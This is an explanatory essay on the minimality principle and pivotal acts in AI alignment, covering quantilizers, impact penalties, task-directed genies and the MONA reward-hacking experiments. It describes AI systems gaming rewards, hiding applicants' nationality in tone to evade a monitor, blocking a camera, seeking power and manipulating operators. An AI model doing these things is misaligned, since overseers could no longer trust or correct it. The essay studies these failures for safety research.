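# Searching for the Least Dangerous Sufficient Act as an Alignment Research Strategy

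## What the search looks for and why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of domains as humans can, or wider. AI alignment is the problem of building such a system so that it does what its makers intend. Some alignment researchers expect that an AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and they have asked what the first developer to build an AGI should do with it. Between about 2015 and 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed that the developer give the AGI one job, big enough to keep later AGIs from destroying the world. Among the jobs that would achieve this, the developer should choose the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI. Yudkowsky calls this rule the minimality principle, and applying it mostly means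 searching for that job.

### Why a harmless AI settles nothing

A careful developer may build the first AGI and never misuse it, but other developers will follow, and one of them may be careless. Yudkowsky sketched a best case in a September 2021 written debate with AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment. In it, only a very few actors have AGI for three months to two years, and they can decide not to scale it up to lethal strength. After that, too many people have code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he similarly estimates that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Even if every powerful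 actor held back, this would only delay the deadline, because over time weaker actors would become able to build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power.

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AGI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. (LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines it more broadly, to include any time when people could destroy all of civilization, for instance by nuclear war.) Building a weak AI does not end the acute risk period in the narrower sense. An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example of a very passively safe object is a sponge, but a sponge doesn't stop a rival lab, in his telling Facebook AI Research, from destroying the world six months later when it catches up. He reports that people keep proposing to use AI only for some safe-sounding task,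 and that one of two replies nearly always applies. Either the task takes powerful thinking that isn't passively safe or, more often, doing the task doesn't stop the rival lab. He compares an AI strong enough to stop the rival to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the design properties that keep it from melting down.

There is decent evidence on how fast followers catch up, though it concerns today's language models and not the last step to world-destroying AGI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according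 to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged by an average of four months since January.

Those lags mostly fall within Yudkowsky's window, toward its short end. They are lags between models on benchmarks, though, and a lab that kept its best system private could hold a longer lead than the index records. The argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. A five-year lead would give the first developer more time for safety work, but a harmless AI would still leave the world in danger when that lead ended. The argument does rely on the premise that an AGI built without great care destroys the world, so a reader who rejects that premise can reject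 most of what follows from it.

### The least dangerous thinking

Yudkowsky claims in *Minimality principle* (an entry he last edited in October 2017 for the online encyclopedia Arbital) that at the time of the first AGI, a slightly more powerful AI is also slightly more dangerous. He concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world six months later. The least dangerous plan, in his sense, is the one that needs the least dangerous cognition, meaning kinds of reasoning that could produce a catastrophe if the AI's goals were wrong. A plan with few risky-looking physical actions may therefore still be a bad choice.

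In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky compared two possible jobs for an AGI. One is to engineer nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, and the other is to solve the alignment problem and hand over the answer. He said that both are lethally dangerous but that the alignment research is worse, though it sounds less alarming, because it seems to require an AI that can write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. An AI with those abilities and wrong goals is well placed to build something smarter than itself or to manipulate the people who check its work. Ngo had suggested that solving intellectual problems is safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, so what matters is which dangerous strategies come within easy reach of the system while it thinks about the problem.

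Ngo wasn't convinced. He found it plausible that people could build AIs that understand the world significantly better than humans do while being significantly less "agentic", by which he meant roughly less inclined to pursue goals, and he expected that people could question such a system fairly safely. Yudkowsky supplies no scale of dangerous cognition, so anyone applying the principle has to rank the candidates by judgement, and Ngo would judge research jobs to be much safer than Yudkowsky does.

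The same principle applies to the AI's own thinking, so if a kind of thought is dangerous but the job sometimes needs it, the AI should have as few thoughts of that kind as possible. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that asks how to reach a goal using strategies from every possible domain. To take an invented case, suppose the goal is to get a bridge through its safety inspection. A search within structural engineering turns up thicker cables, while a search across every domain also turns up ways to bribe the inspector. Yudkowsky proposes that most routine operations search within one domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers. The AI would need permission to start one and would wait for its operators to check the results before continuing. In a conversation with Ngo, he guessed that the first workable alignment solution would be 98% not thinking about topics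 that the job doesn't need and that are close to dangerous inventions. The other 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a lethal strategy inside it.

An AI built to perform the least dangerous sufficient act would still have dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky holds that whatever makes a system good at driving red cars also makes it able to drive blue ones, so a developer can at most aim for a system that refuses to drive the blue ones. Designs for limited AGI therefore try to restrict how the AI uses its abilities. One such design is task-directed AGI, which carries out human orders of limited scope.

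### A deliberately strict definition

A pivotal act is an action that greatly and lastingly raises the chance of a good outcome, for instance by ending the acute risk period. In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky writes that it "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He calls it a guarded term, one that people should take care not to stretch, because when someone shows that a project matters less than its supporters thought, the supporters have a motive to argue that it is still relevant in some roundabout way.

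The roundabout route often runs through what Yudkowsky describes as a large pool of goodness, meaning that the project contributes to something good that many other things also contribute to. One of his examples is a machine that can only confirm that chosen mathematical statements are provable. The machine might advance mathematics, which helps alignment research. But many other things help alignment research too, and the world would still be in about as much danger after the machine had run. He also imagines a researcher who wants a grant for AI safety and proposes a paper on robotic cars and unemployment in trucking. Unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostility could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link in that argument holds, the effect on the final outcome may be tiny. Yudkowsky suspects that such papers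 are appealing partly because researchers know beforehand that they can finish them.

His contrasting case is a limited AGI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies, or uploads, at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they get about 27 years of work done in a calendar day. The uploads still have to solve alignment and might fail, so the act doesn't save the world on its own. Yudkowsky still counts it as pivotal because the uploads wouldn't exist without it, and because it gives the researchers time to check their work when they would otherwise be racing everyone else.

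He also compares the situation to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, and they are red if good and black if fatal. All the other cards are lesser developments. The deal continues until an ace turns up or another card stops it. A joker that permanently keeps the aces from appearing is hugely important, though not necessarily good. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, and Yudkowsky puts the uploads in this category. A card that slows the deal by 1% is not pivotal, nor is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though the latter would be welcome. He uses the comparison to answer the argument that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AIs because that is what customers want. He considers a voice assistant another ordinary card, after which the deal continues.

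That leaves a wide gap between 51% and 90%. On Yudkowsky's list, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) clearly don't qualify. He marks two cases as borderline: a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. So the definition rules out the hopeless candidates, as he intended, but doesn't set an exact threshold for the serious ones.

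In the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter added that a delay qualifies only if it comes with some way of turning the extra time into a lasting win. For example, if a further plan would succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years of delay are enough. The commenter preferred acts that provide as much time as the work turns out to need, because forecasts of what people will accomplish in a fixed number of years often fail.

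Another commenter under the same post wanted to retire the term "pivotal act", arguing that it puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and nudges people toward heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening in many places and layering their defences so that failures don't spread. The critic expected most AI safety to come about in the same way, and thought that developers would increasingly want alignment for their own reasons, because aligned systems perform better. A defender of the term answered that rules of thumb about complex systems are too general to help anyone recognise an exception, and that AGI is a new kind of event with its own dynamics. The defender seems right about the rules of thumb, but the reply doesn't answer the point about developers' incentives, which is a specific claim about AI. The critic didn't claim, however, that those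 incentives would be enough for safety. Raemon thought that a single decisive act may not be necessary, but that many plans that all sound helpful can still fail, even together, to end the acute risk period.

### From a good future back to a minimal AGI

In a December fundraising post, MIRI (2017) explained how such an act fits into a larger picture. Its staff started with the outcome they wanted and asked how it would most likely come about. They then asked the same question about each answer until they reached something people could already work on.

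1. In the long run, humanity figures out what the best possible future is and brings it about. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much about that future with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Avoiding that haste takes a stable period, during which people can improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem for autonomous AGI.
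3. Before a stable period can begin, the acute risk period has to end. Under the threat of catastrophe within decades, people would be making irreversible decisions against the clock.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI saw several plausible ones and did not list them.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology in time is for task-directed AGI to develop it. MIRI expected AGI to come before any other technology that could end the period, and expected a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks to be enough.
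6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities that the job requires.

To get that far, MIRI thought, a project would need a technological lead long enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. It would also need strong security, a trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all of these conditions. The developers would also have to know which problems each part of their system was working on and how the parts fitted together. That knowledge depends on choosing, well in advance, approaches to AGI that allow it, and MIRI aimed its own research at this last requirement.

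Every link is a guess about what is most likely, and MIRI said in a footnote that less likely paths also deserved some of the world's effort. The important link for the search is between ending the acute risk period and some particular technology, and there is little published reasoning for it. In the comments on the follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a reader asked when MIRI would publish the further explanation it had promised. The reply was that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. The reader then asked which technologies MIRI had meant, and guessed brain emulation and intelligence enhancement.

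*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected two misreadings. Some people had taken the list for MIRI's own plan. MIRI wasn't trying to develop AGI, and meant the list as the course of events that would surprise it least if things went well. Others had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do the bare minimum of alignment work and then deploy. MIRI actually advised developers to make alignment the top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to the minimum, because each capability they have to align adds difficulty and points of failure.

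A good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system ends up much smarter than its builders intended, so its safety shouldn't depend mainly on the system being weak. One commenter asked about a system with a known flaw that would show only at large scale, and proposed running it well below that scale. The reply was that a project that has to rely heavily on this for its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. According to the same reply, a system that never searches for the unwanted solutions is more promising than one that searches for them and fails because its builders gave it too little hardware.

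### The two tests

The search evaluates each candidate act for the AGI on two criteria, whether the act would be sufficient and how dangerous a system it needs. A sufficient act would by itself end the acute risk period or decisively change the conditions for ending it. Meeting only one criterion is trivial. Yudkowsky points out in Arbital that Google Maps is absolutely safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but nobody can perform a pivotal act with either. It is hard to meet both because most interesting tasks turn out to need general cognitive abilities. Yudkowsky denies that there is a weak pivotal act, meaning a sufficient act that a passively safe AI could perform.

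The example below uses invented numbers to show how the tests conflict. Let s be the chance that the system stays safe, and let q be the chance that the act suffices if it does. Assume that an unsafe system is fatal and that nothing else can save the world. Humanity then survives only if the system stays safe and the act suffices, which has probability s × q. The three candidates are a machine that only proves theorems, an AGI that uploads researchers, and an AGI that destroys the world's AI chips.

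| Act | s (system stays safe) | q (act suffices) | s × q (survival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Uploading researchers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Destroying chips | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Taken literally, the minimality principle means ruling out the acts that aren't sufficient and choosing the least dangerous of the rest. But no act is certain to suffice, so someone has to set a pass mark for q. At 0.5, uploading and chip destruction both pass, and the principle selects uploading because its system is more likely to stay safe. Raising the pass mark to 0.7 leaves only chip destruction, which offers half the chance of survival that uploading does. The choice therefore depends on where one sets "sufficient", which the strict definition leaves open among serious candidates. A developer could avoid the pass mark by choosing the act with the highest s × q, which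 here is uploading, but would then need believable estimates of both numbers for every act.

The assumption that nothing else can save the world matters at least as much. Let b be the chance that the world survives by some other route when the system stays safe but its act falls short. The chance of survival is then s × (q + (1 − q) × b). If b is 0.3, that chance is about 0.30 for the proof machine, 0.22 for uploading and 0.09 for chip destruction. The proof machine now looks best even though it is nearly useless, because almost all of its 0.30 is the chance the world had without it. It overtakes uploading once b reaches about 0.2. On these numbers, the case for running a dangerous AGI depends on the world's other chances being worse than about one in five, and Yudkowsky thinks they are far worse.

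## How a limited task is meant to make an AGI safer

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) sets the practice problem of building an AGI that people can safely tell to paint every car on Earth pink. The hard part is limiting how the AGI carries out the order. Without restraint, it might fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight in case it counts as a car. It might use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. It might release self-replicating machines that go on replicating after the last car is done, or build a second AI that paints the cars and then keeps going. Even an AGI that paints only cars has to avoid running over people nearby or using cheap paint that is poisonous. Yudkowsky also wants the AGI to have an abort button that stops any machines already at work, and to ask before developing new technology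 or taking over new resources.

Like painting cars pink, a sufficient act is a single task. It would probably be worldwide in scale, and the AGI should stop once the task is done.

### Orders instead of long-term goals

A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. A genie ordered to paint cars pink would do so and leave it to its users to judge whether the world is better with pink cars, while a sovereign would decide that for itself.

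Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why a genie might be easier to build safely:

1. Its users can answer questions before and during the job, for instance about whether a rusted wreck still counts as a car. This helps only if the AGI notices that the case is ambiguous.
2. It can get by with limited abilities. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, while a car painter needs only enough power to paint cars.
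3. The job ends. It takes place in a limited region, over a limited time, and once it is complete there is nothing more to gain from further effort.
4. Its makers have to describe only what safe car painting is. For a sovereign they would have to describe everything that humans value.

The last reason assumes that users can find an order that is both valuable and pivotal, which is the problem the search is trying to solve. Arbital also suggests that moving from a sovereign to a genie might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky still advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, because that produces a fuller list of problems to check a genie design against.

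Arbital distinguishes three subtypes of genie. An oracle only answers questions, possibly from a restricted set, so it could tell people how to paint the cars but not paint them. A known-algorithm AI modifies itself little or not at all, so its methods of thinking stay mostly known and stable. A behaviorist genie understands matter and technology very well but has at most crude models of minds.

All of these systems first have to learn what their users mean by a car. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of problems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano retold a story he had heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot held the block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, when it was far away. As Christiano remembered it, the researchers fixed this by also giving the robot data on the position of its joints. For such problems,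 Yudkowsky proposes using a conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the known examples and includes as little else as possible. A conservative painting system would paint things that closely resemble the cars it has seen, and would choose something like spray guns over nanotechnology.

MIRI included several of these limits in its research agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight research topics, including conservative concepts, measures of impact and ways to make a system pursue its goals "without trying too hard". Some are meant to make a system error-tolerant, so that it avoids large side effects even if its makers described the goal imperfectly.

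### Why a finished job invites more work

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Paint as many cars as possible" isn't a task in this sense because it has no end. "All existing cars are pink by noon on Friday" looks like a task, because the AI scores 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and can't score higher than 1.

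The AI can never be certain that every car is pink. Its cameras may be faulty, its memory may contain an error, or somebody may have a car under a tarpaulin in a barn. An AI that maximizes its expected score therefore maximizes the probability that every car is pink, which never reaches exactly 1. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success scores higher than one with a 0.999 chance, even if the improvement requires a million inspection drones. Another check can always raise the probability a little, so the AI can keep working until it has used up everything it can reach.

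One repair is to tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It can then pick a reasonable plan, carry it out and stop, and according to Arbital this goal is a proper task as far as anyone knows. But the rule allows restraint without requiring it. Covering the planet in painting machines would also meet the 95% threshold, as would a plan in which the AI replaces itself with one that maximizes, and nothing in the rule forbids destroying the world. The AI's internal routines need limited goals too, because a single routine that tries to save memory "as far as possible" reintroduces an unlimited goal.

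### Choosing from plans that people trust

Mild optimization means not trying too hard. A mildly optimizing AI paints the cars well enough and doesn't look for strange ways to make the result very slightly better. This would also protect the AI's other limits. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that an AI that pushes a flawed safety measure to its extreme tends to find the flaw, while one that stops at "good enough" is less likely to find it.

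Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalized the idea as a quantilizer. It needs a trusted distribution, which is a list of possible plans with a probability for each, such as the probability that a human would carry it out. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction f of the total probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability. If the distribution is based on human behavior, the quantilizer imitates humans at f = 1. As f shrinks, it behaves more and more like a maximizer.

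The safety guarantee takes one step to derive. Write p(a) for the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution and c(a) for the harm it does, where harm is zero or more. Throwing out the worse plans leaves a total probability of f, so scaling the rest back up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by 1/f. No plan ends up with a probability above p(a)/f. Adding up p(a)/f × c(a) over all plans gives

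expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/f) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% of plans causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The guarantee holds even if nobody can tell which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best an AI can do under a limit of this kind. According to *when to use quantilization*, no other method reaches a higher expected score if no plan may become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

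How useful the guarantee is depends on the job. If one trusted plan in 10,000 for painting the cars ends in catastrophe, a base harm of 0.0001, then with f = 0.01 the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, or 1%, which some developers might accept. But if only one trusted plan in a billion would get every car painted, the quantilizer needs an f of about one billionth to be likely to pick a plan that works, and the bound becomes 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, that bound is uninformative, as it is for any f of 0.0001 or less at this base harm. For the bound to be 1% with an f of one billionth, only one trusted plan in 100 billion could end in catastrophe.

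So the bound helps only if trusted plans succeed much more often than they end in disaster. This condition is hard to meet for a sufficient act, because if ordinary human plans often ended the acute risk period, nobody would need an AGI to do it. Arbital similarly notes that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if these are very improbable to begin with. If the condition isn't met, the quantilizer may still be safe, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. Someone could try to construct a better trusted distribution, for example from plans by expert teams, but *Embedded Agency* asks where any such distribution is supposed to come from.

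MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability multiply over successive choices. If a job takes five choices, each with f = 0.01, a particular sequence can become 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. However, a quantilizer does better than the AI that accepts any plan above 95%. Humans rarely hand their decisions to a maximizing AI, so a quantilizer built on human behaviour will rarely do so either.

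The more recent *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization restricts all planning and execution, and that it reduces performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

### Penalising side effects

A low-impact AGI tries to change as little as possible beyond what the job requires. Arbital's *Low impact* examines a version that penalizes each plan in proportion to the expected distance between the world after the plan and the world in which the AGI did nothing. The hope is that "large effect" is a simpler idea than "bad effect". Telling an AGI which of a million possible changes are bad requires a great deal of information about human values, and a developer who leaves one out may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

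Yudkowsky and others have found many ways for such a penalty to go wrong. An AGI might stop people from noticing that their cars are pink, since their surprise counts as an effect. If asked to cure cancer, it might kill other people to keep the death rate where it was. The weather is chaotic, so any action eventually moves all the air in the atmosphere, and the AGI might conclude that deliberately causing a hurricane adds nothing to its impact. It might also seize control of the weather, or of whole galaxies, to hold everything in the state it would have had otherwise. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noticed that the penalty can also fail when two AGIs each stand ready to finish the job if the other doesn't. Each calculates that its own impact is almost zero, because the cars would turn pink even without it.

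A sufficient act has a more basic conflict with an impact penalty, because the act is supposed to have an enormous effect. Suppose repainting the world's cars counts as 1,000 units of impact and a large paint spill adds 1. Leaving 1% of the cars unpainted reduces the impact by 10 units, ten times as much as preventing the spill. A simple penalty therefore rewards leaving the job incomplete more than avoiding side effects. An AGI meant to stop others from destroying the world would have a reason to choose a version of the act that probably fails.

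The developer therefore has to exempt the intended effect, but it is hard to say where that effect ends. Exempting everything that follows from a pink car would also exempt self-replicating pink paint. Exempting only the good consequences would require the AGI to know which consequences are good, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbital considers exempting whatever most ways of doing the job would cause. This would exempt the owner noticing the new color, but not paint that eats bystanders. However, an AGI that shuts down a nuclear plant should release less radioactivity than a typical shutdown would, so "typical" isn't the right standard either.

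Later researchers have defined more exact penalties. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes one of them, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. A car-painting AI that bought all the world's paint factories would be penalised because it would become much more capable of many other things. That seems a sensible check on gaining power, but the power to stop every careless AI developer in the world is useful for many other goals too, so this penalty would also need an exemption.

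A less ambitious use may still work despite these problems. The AGI could sort the expected effects of its plan by size and show the operators all the large ones before it starts. This would work best for an act with few large effects, because people could check and approve every one.

### Keeping whole subjects off limits

A developer can also try to keep an AGI from thinking about certain subjects at all, and the main proposal limits how it thinks about minds. Arbital warns that an AI that models people in great detail could manipulate its operators, and that its models might themselves be conscious. An AI that models distant superintelligences or understands its own design too well brings further dangers, including easier self-improvement. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* therefore describes an AGI that may model minds only with an approved class of simple models. Such an AGI could still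 be extremely good at engineering, and Arbital lists it among the few open candidates for a limited AI that is both safer to build and strong enough for some pivotal acts.

Painting cars seems to need little psychology, but a ban on modeling humans is still hard to enforce. The AGI must avoid pedestrians, so it needs some model of how people move. Its makers would have to approve a class of models simple enough not to be conscious. They would also need to detect every case in which the AGI models a human, including indirect cases such as modeling traffic, which humans partly influence. With a known-algorithm AI, people could approve each new subject by hand, but this would be a heavy burden if the AI tried to open a new subject involving humans every second.

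The ban also makes it harder for an AGI to understand what its users want, even when their orders are simple, because it can't model them. A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also thought that if an AGI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in some other way. MIRI's own agenda gives this second objection some support, since Taylor and colleagues write that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends critically on the system not knowing a discoverable fact. A defender could answer that the first AGI needs the ban only until it has finished one job, which may be true if the job is short.

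The choice of act matters more for a ban on modelling minds than for the other limits. The ban is compatible with a job that consists of materials science and machinery, but not with persuading governments. Uploading human researchers is harder to classify because it requires precise knowledge of brains.

### What the limits work against

Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes two obstacles that affect all of these designs. The first, which also came up with the red and blue cars, is that an AGI probably has no separate module for each subject, so its makers can't build one module strong and another weak. An AGI good enough to organise the repainting of a billion cars has learned a lot about logistics that would also help it do other things. The second is that the standard kind of agent picks whichever action has the highest expected score and has no separate "drive" to remove. Many people have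 suggested limiting an AGI's ambition by removing its drive or its emotions, but *Limited AGI* argues that they are probably not picturing this kind of agent.

The second obstacle is that more power helps with almost any goal. A car painter with more money, computers and factories can paint more reliably, and so can one that nobody can switch off. Its makers would have to remove the incentive to gain power everywhere it arises in the system. Arbital's advice is again that the AGI should never search for ways to gain power.

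The users of a task-directed AGI could also misuse it. The makers of a sovereign are tempted to do this mainly while they are building it, but a task-directed AGI remains a temptation for as long as they can give it orders, which Arbital calls its obvious disadvantage. Bounded goals and impact penalties affect how the AGI carries out an order, but they don't determine whose orders it refuses. A group that can make an AGI repaint every car in the world can presumably also make it disable them all. A minimal AGI with only the abilities for one job would reduce the temptation, though the abilities needed for a sufficient act are likely to be useful for seizing power too.

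### Does waiting for orders make an AGI safer?

Christiano doubted that having people give the orders makes a genie much safer. He favoured what he called act-based agents, which can predict what a person would ask for or approve of and act on the prediction. In the comments on Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, he supported this view by imagining a change to any genie that behaves safely with people involved. The modified genie consults them only with a small probability, and otherwise predicts their answer and proceeds as if they had given it. Christiano's weak claim was that this "pseudo-genie" fails catastrophically only if a prediction is inaccurate or if the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, as long as the humans behave sensibly, the faulty prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong.

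He supported the strong claim with a simple example. A pseudo-genie that predicts Christiano's instructions shouldn't predict any that would foreseeably kill him, and it doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to avoid this. He expected most prediction errors to cause harmless failures, since misunderstanding what people want doesn't by itself give an AI alien goals. Real orders, on the other hand, take a lot of human work, which can grow exponentially if people must make every medium-term and long-term decision and need help from other AIs that also wait for human decisions.

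Yudkowsky (2015), in the comment *My weak claim is that the...*, mostly accepted the weak claim, with conditions. If the AI only simulated the first 99 questions, people who never saw them might answer the hundredth differently. He also doubted that the genies worth building would predict people reliably at the most critical moments. In his example, a human can see into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the human will say "red" for the tenth, but the tenth contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's data but absurd to the human. Small errors can also add up. Suppose people are sure to say something important at some point in a hundred rounds of commands, but nobody can tell in which round. The best prediction for each round leaves it out, so the AI would never predict it, with disastrous results.

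Much of the disagreement is about which things are hard to learn. Yudkowsky thought an AGI could make a burrito with few side effects, and tell people about the large effects it expected, without being able to predict what they would think about AI burrito-making in the long run. Christiano saw little hope of specifying "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky also worried that an AI built to win approval would search for a proposal that people would mistakenly approve and that would then kill them. Christiano thought such a search should never happen in his design.

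Christiano's point about cost is somewhat weaker for a single sufficient act. A developer who needs one job done can have humans make many more of the decisions than a company that runs AIs all day can, although a job with millions of steps would still exhaust the supervisors. His point about knowledge is less affected, since a genie that can follow orders well must already understand its users fairly well. It applies least to the behaviorist genie, which isn't allowed to model people closely enough to predict their orders and so has to wait for them.

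### Results from 2025 and 2026

The exchange took place before anyone could test these ideas on capable language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since tested a related limit in *MONA* (2025). They studied reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one. For example, an AI that paints cars and earns its reward from camera images might first move the cameras so that they show only pink cars.

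Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future reward. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) replaces the future rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the AI learns to maximize r(now) + r(approval). The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. An action that only sets up a later reward, such as moving the camera, earns nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

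Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, with the same feedback for both in each setting:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did well on them and badly on good tests that it hadn't seen. The MONA model earned less reward in training and did better on the unseen tests. Each method had ten training runs.
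- **Reviewing loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the basis of the rewritten text. In the made-up data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
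- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, a program earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. The fully myopic program pushed in one box, as intended.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed model make the final decision. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed model through its tone, so the hack returned. The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on how good it looks beforehand, not on how it turns out. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the original contrast in the box-pushing setting and adds several kinds of learned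 approval, to begin measuring how much the protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

These are small experiments with an old model, and the tasks for the language model had only two steps. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected test answers. It leaves the AI with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about approval. It removes only the incentive that training creates, so an AI that got a bad goal in some other way could still pursue it.

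MONA's main drawback is that an AI trained with it won't learn plans that humans can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never produce it, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The drawback matters most for a sufficient act, since ending the acute risk period may take a plan of this kind. MONA would be much better suited to an act made up of many steps that engineers can each understand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still favours myopic training over weaker optimization in general, because myopic training doesn't reduce performance over short periods.

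*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes limiting agency itself. Its "Scientist AI" is a non-agentic system that would help researchers, including those working on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail on AI agents. It is closer to an oracle than to an agent that paints the cars. Someone would ask it whether a plan for painting them was dangerous, and a different system or a human crew would do the painting. The proposal has the same gap as other harmless AIs, because a careless developer can leave the guardrail out. The Scientist AI could therefore end the acute risk period only through the research it speeds up or through rules that make everyone use it.

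Each of these designs still needs a task. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* lists finding one as an open problem, since the task must suit a limited AI and also make great progress if done correctly. A task might suit a limited AI because its result is exceptionally easy to specify, or because a known-algorithm AI that doesn't improve itself could do it. Proving theorems suits a limited AI very well, but the article expresses doubt that it would make great progress.

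## An AI that only proves theorems

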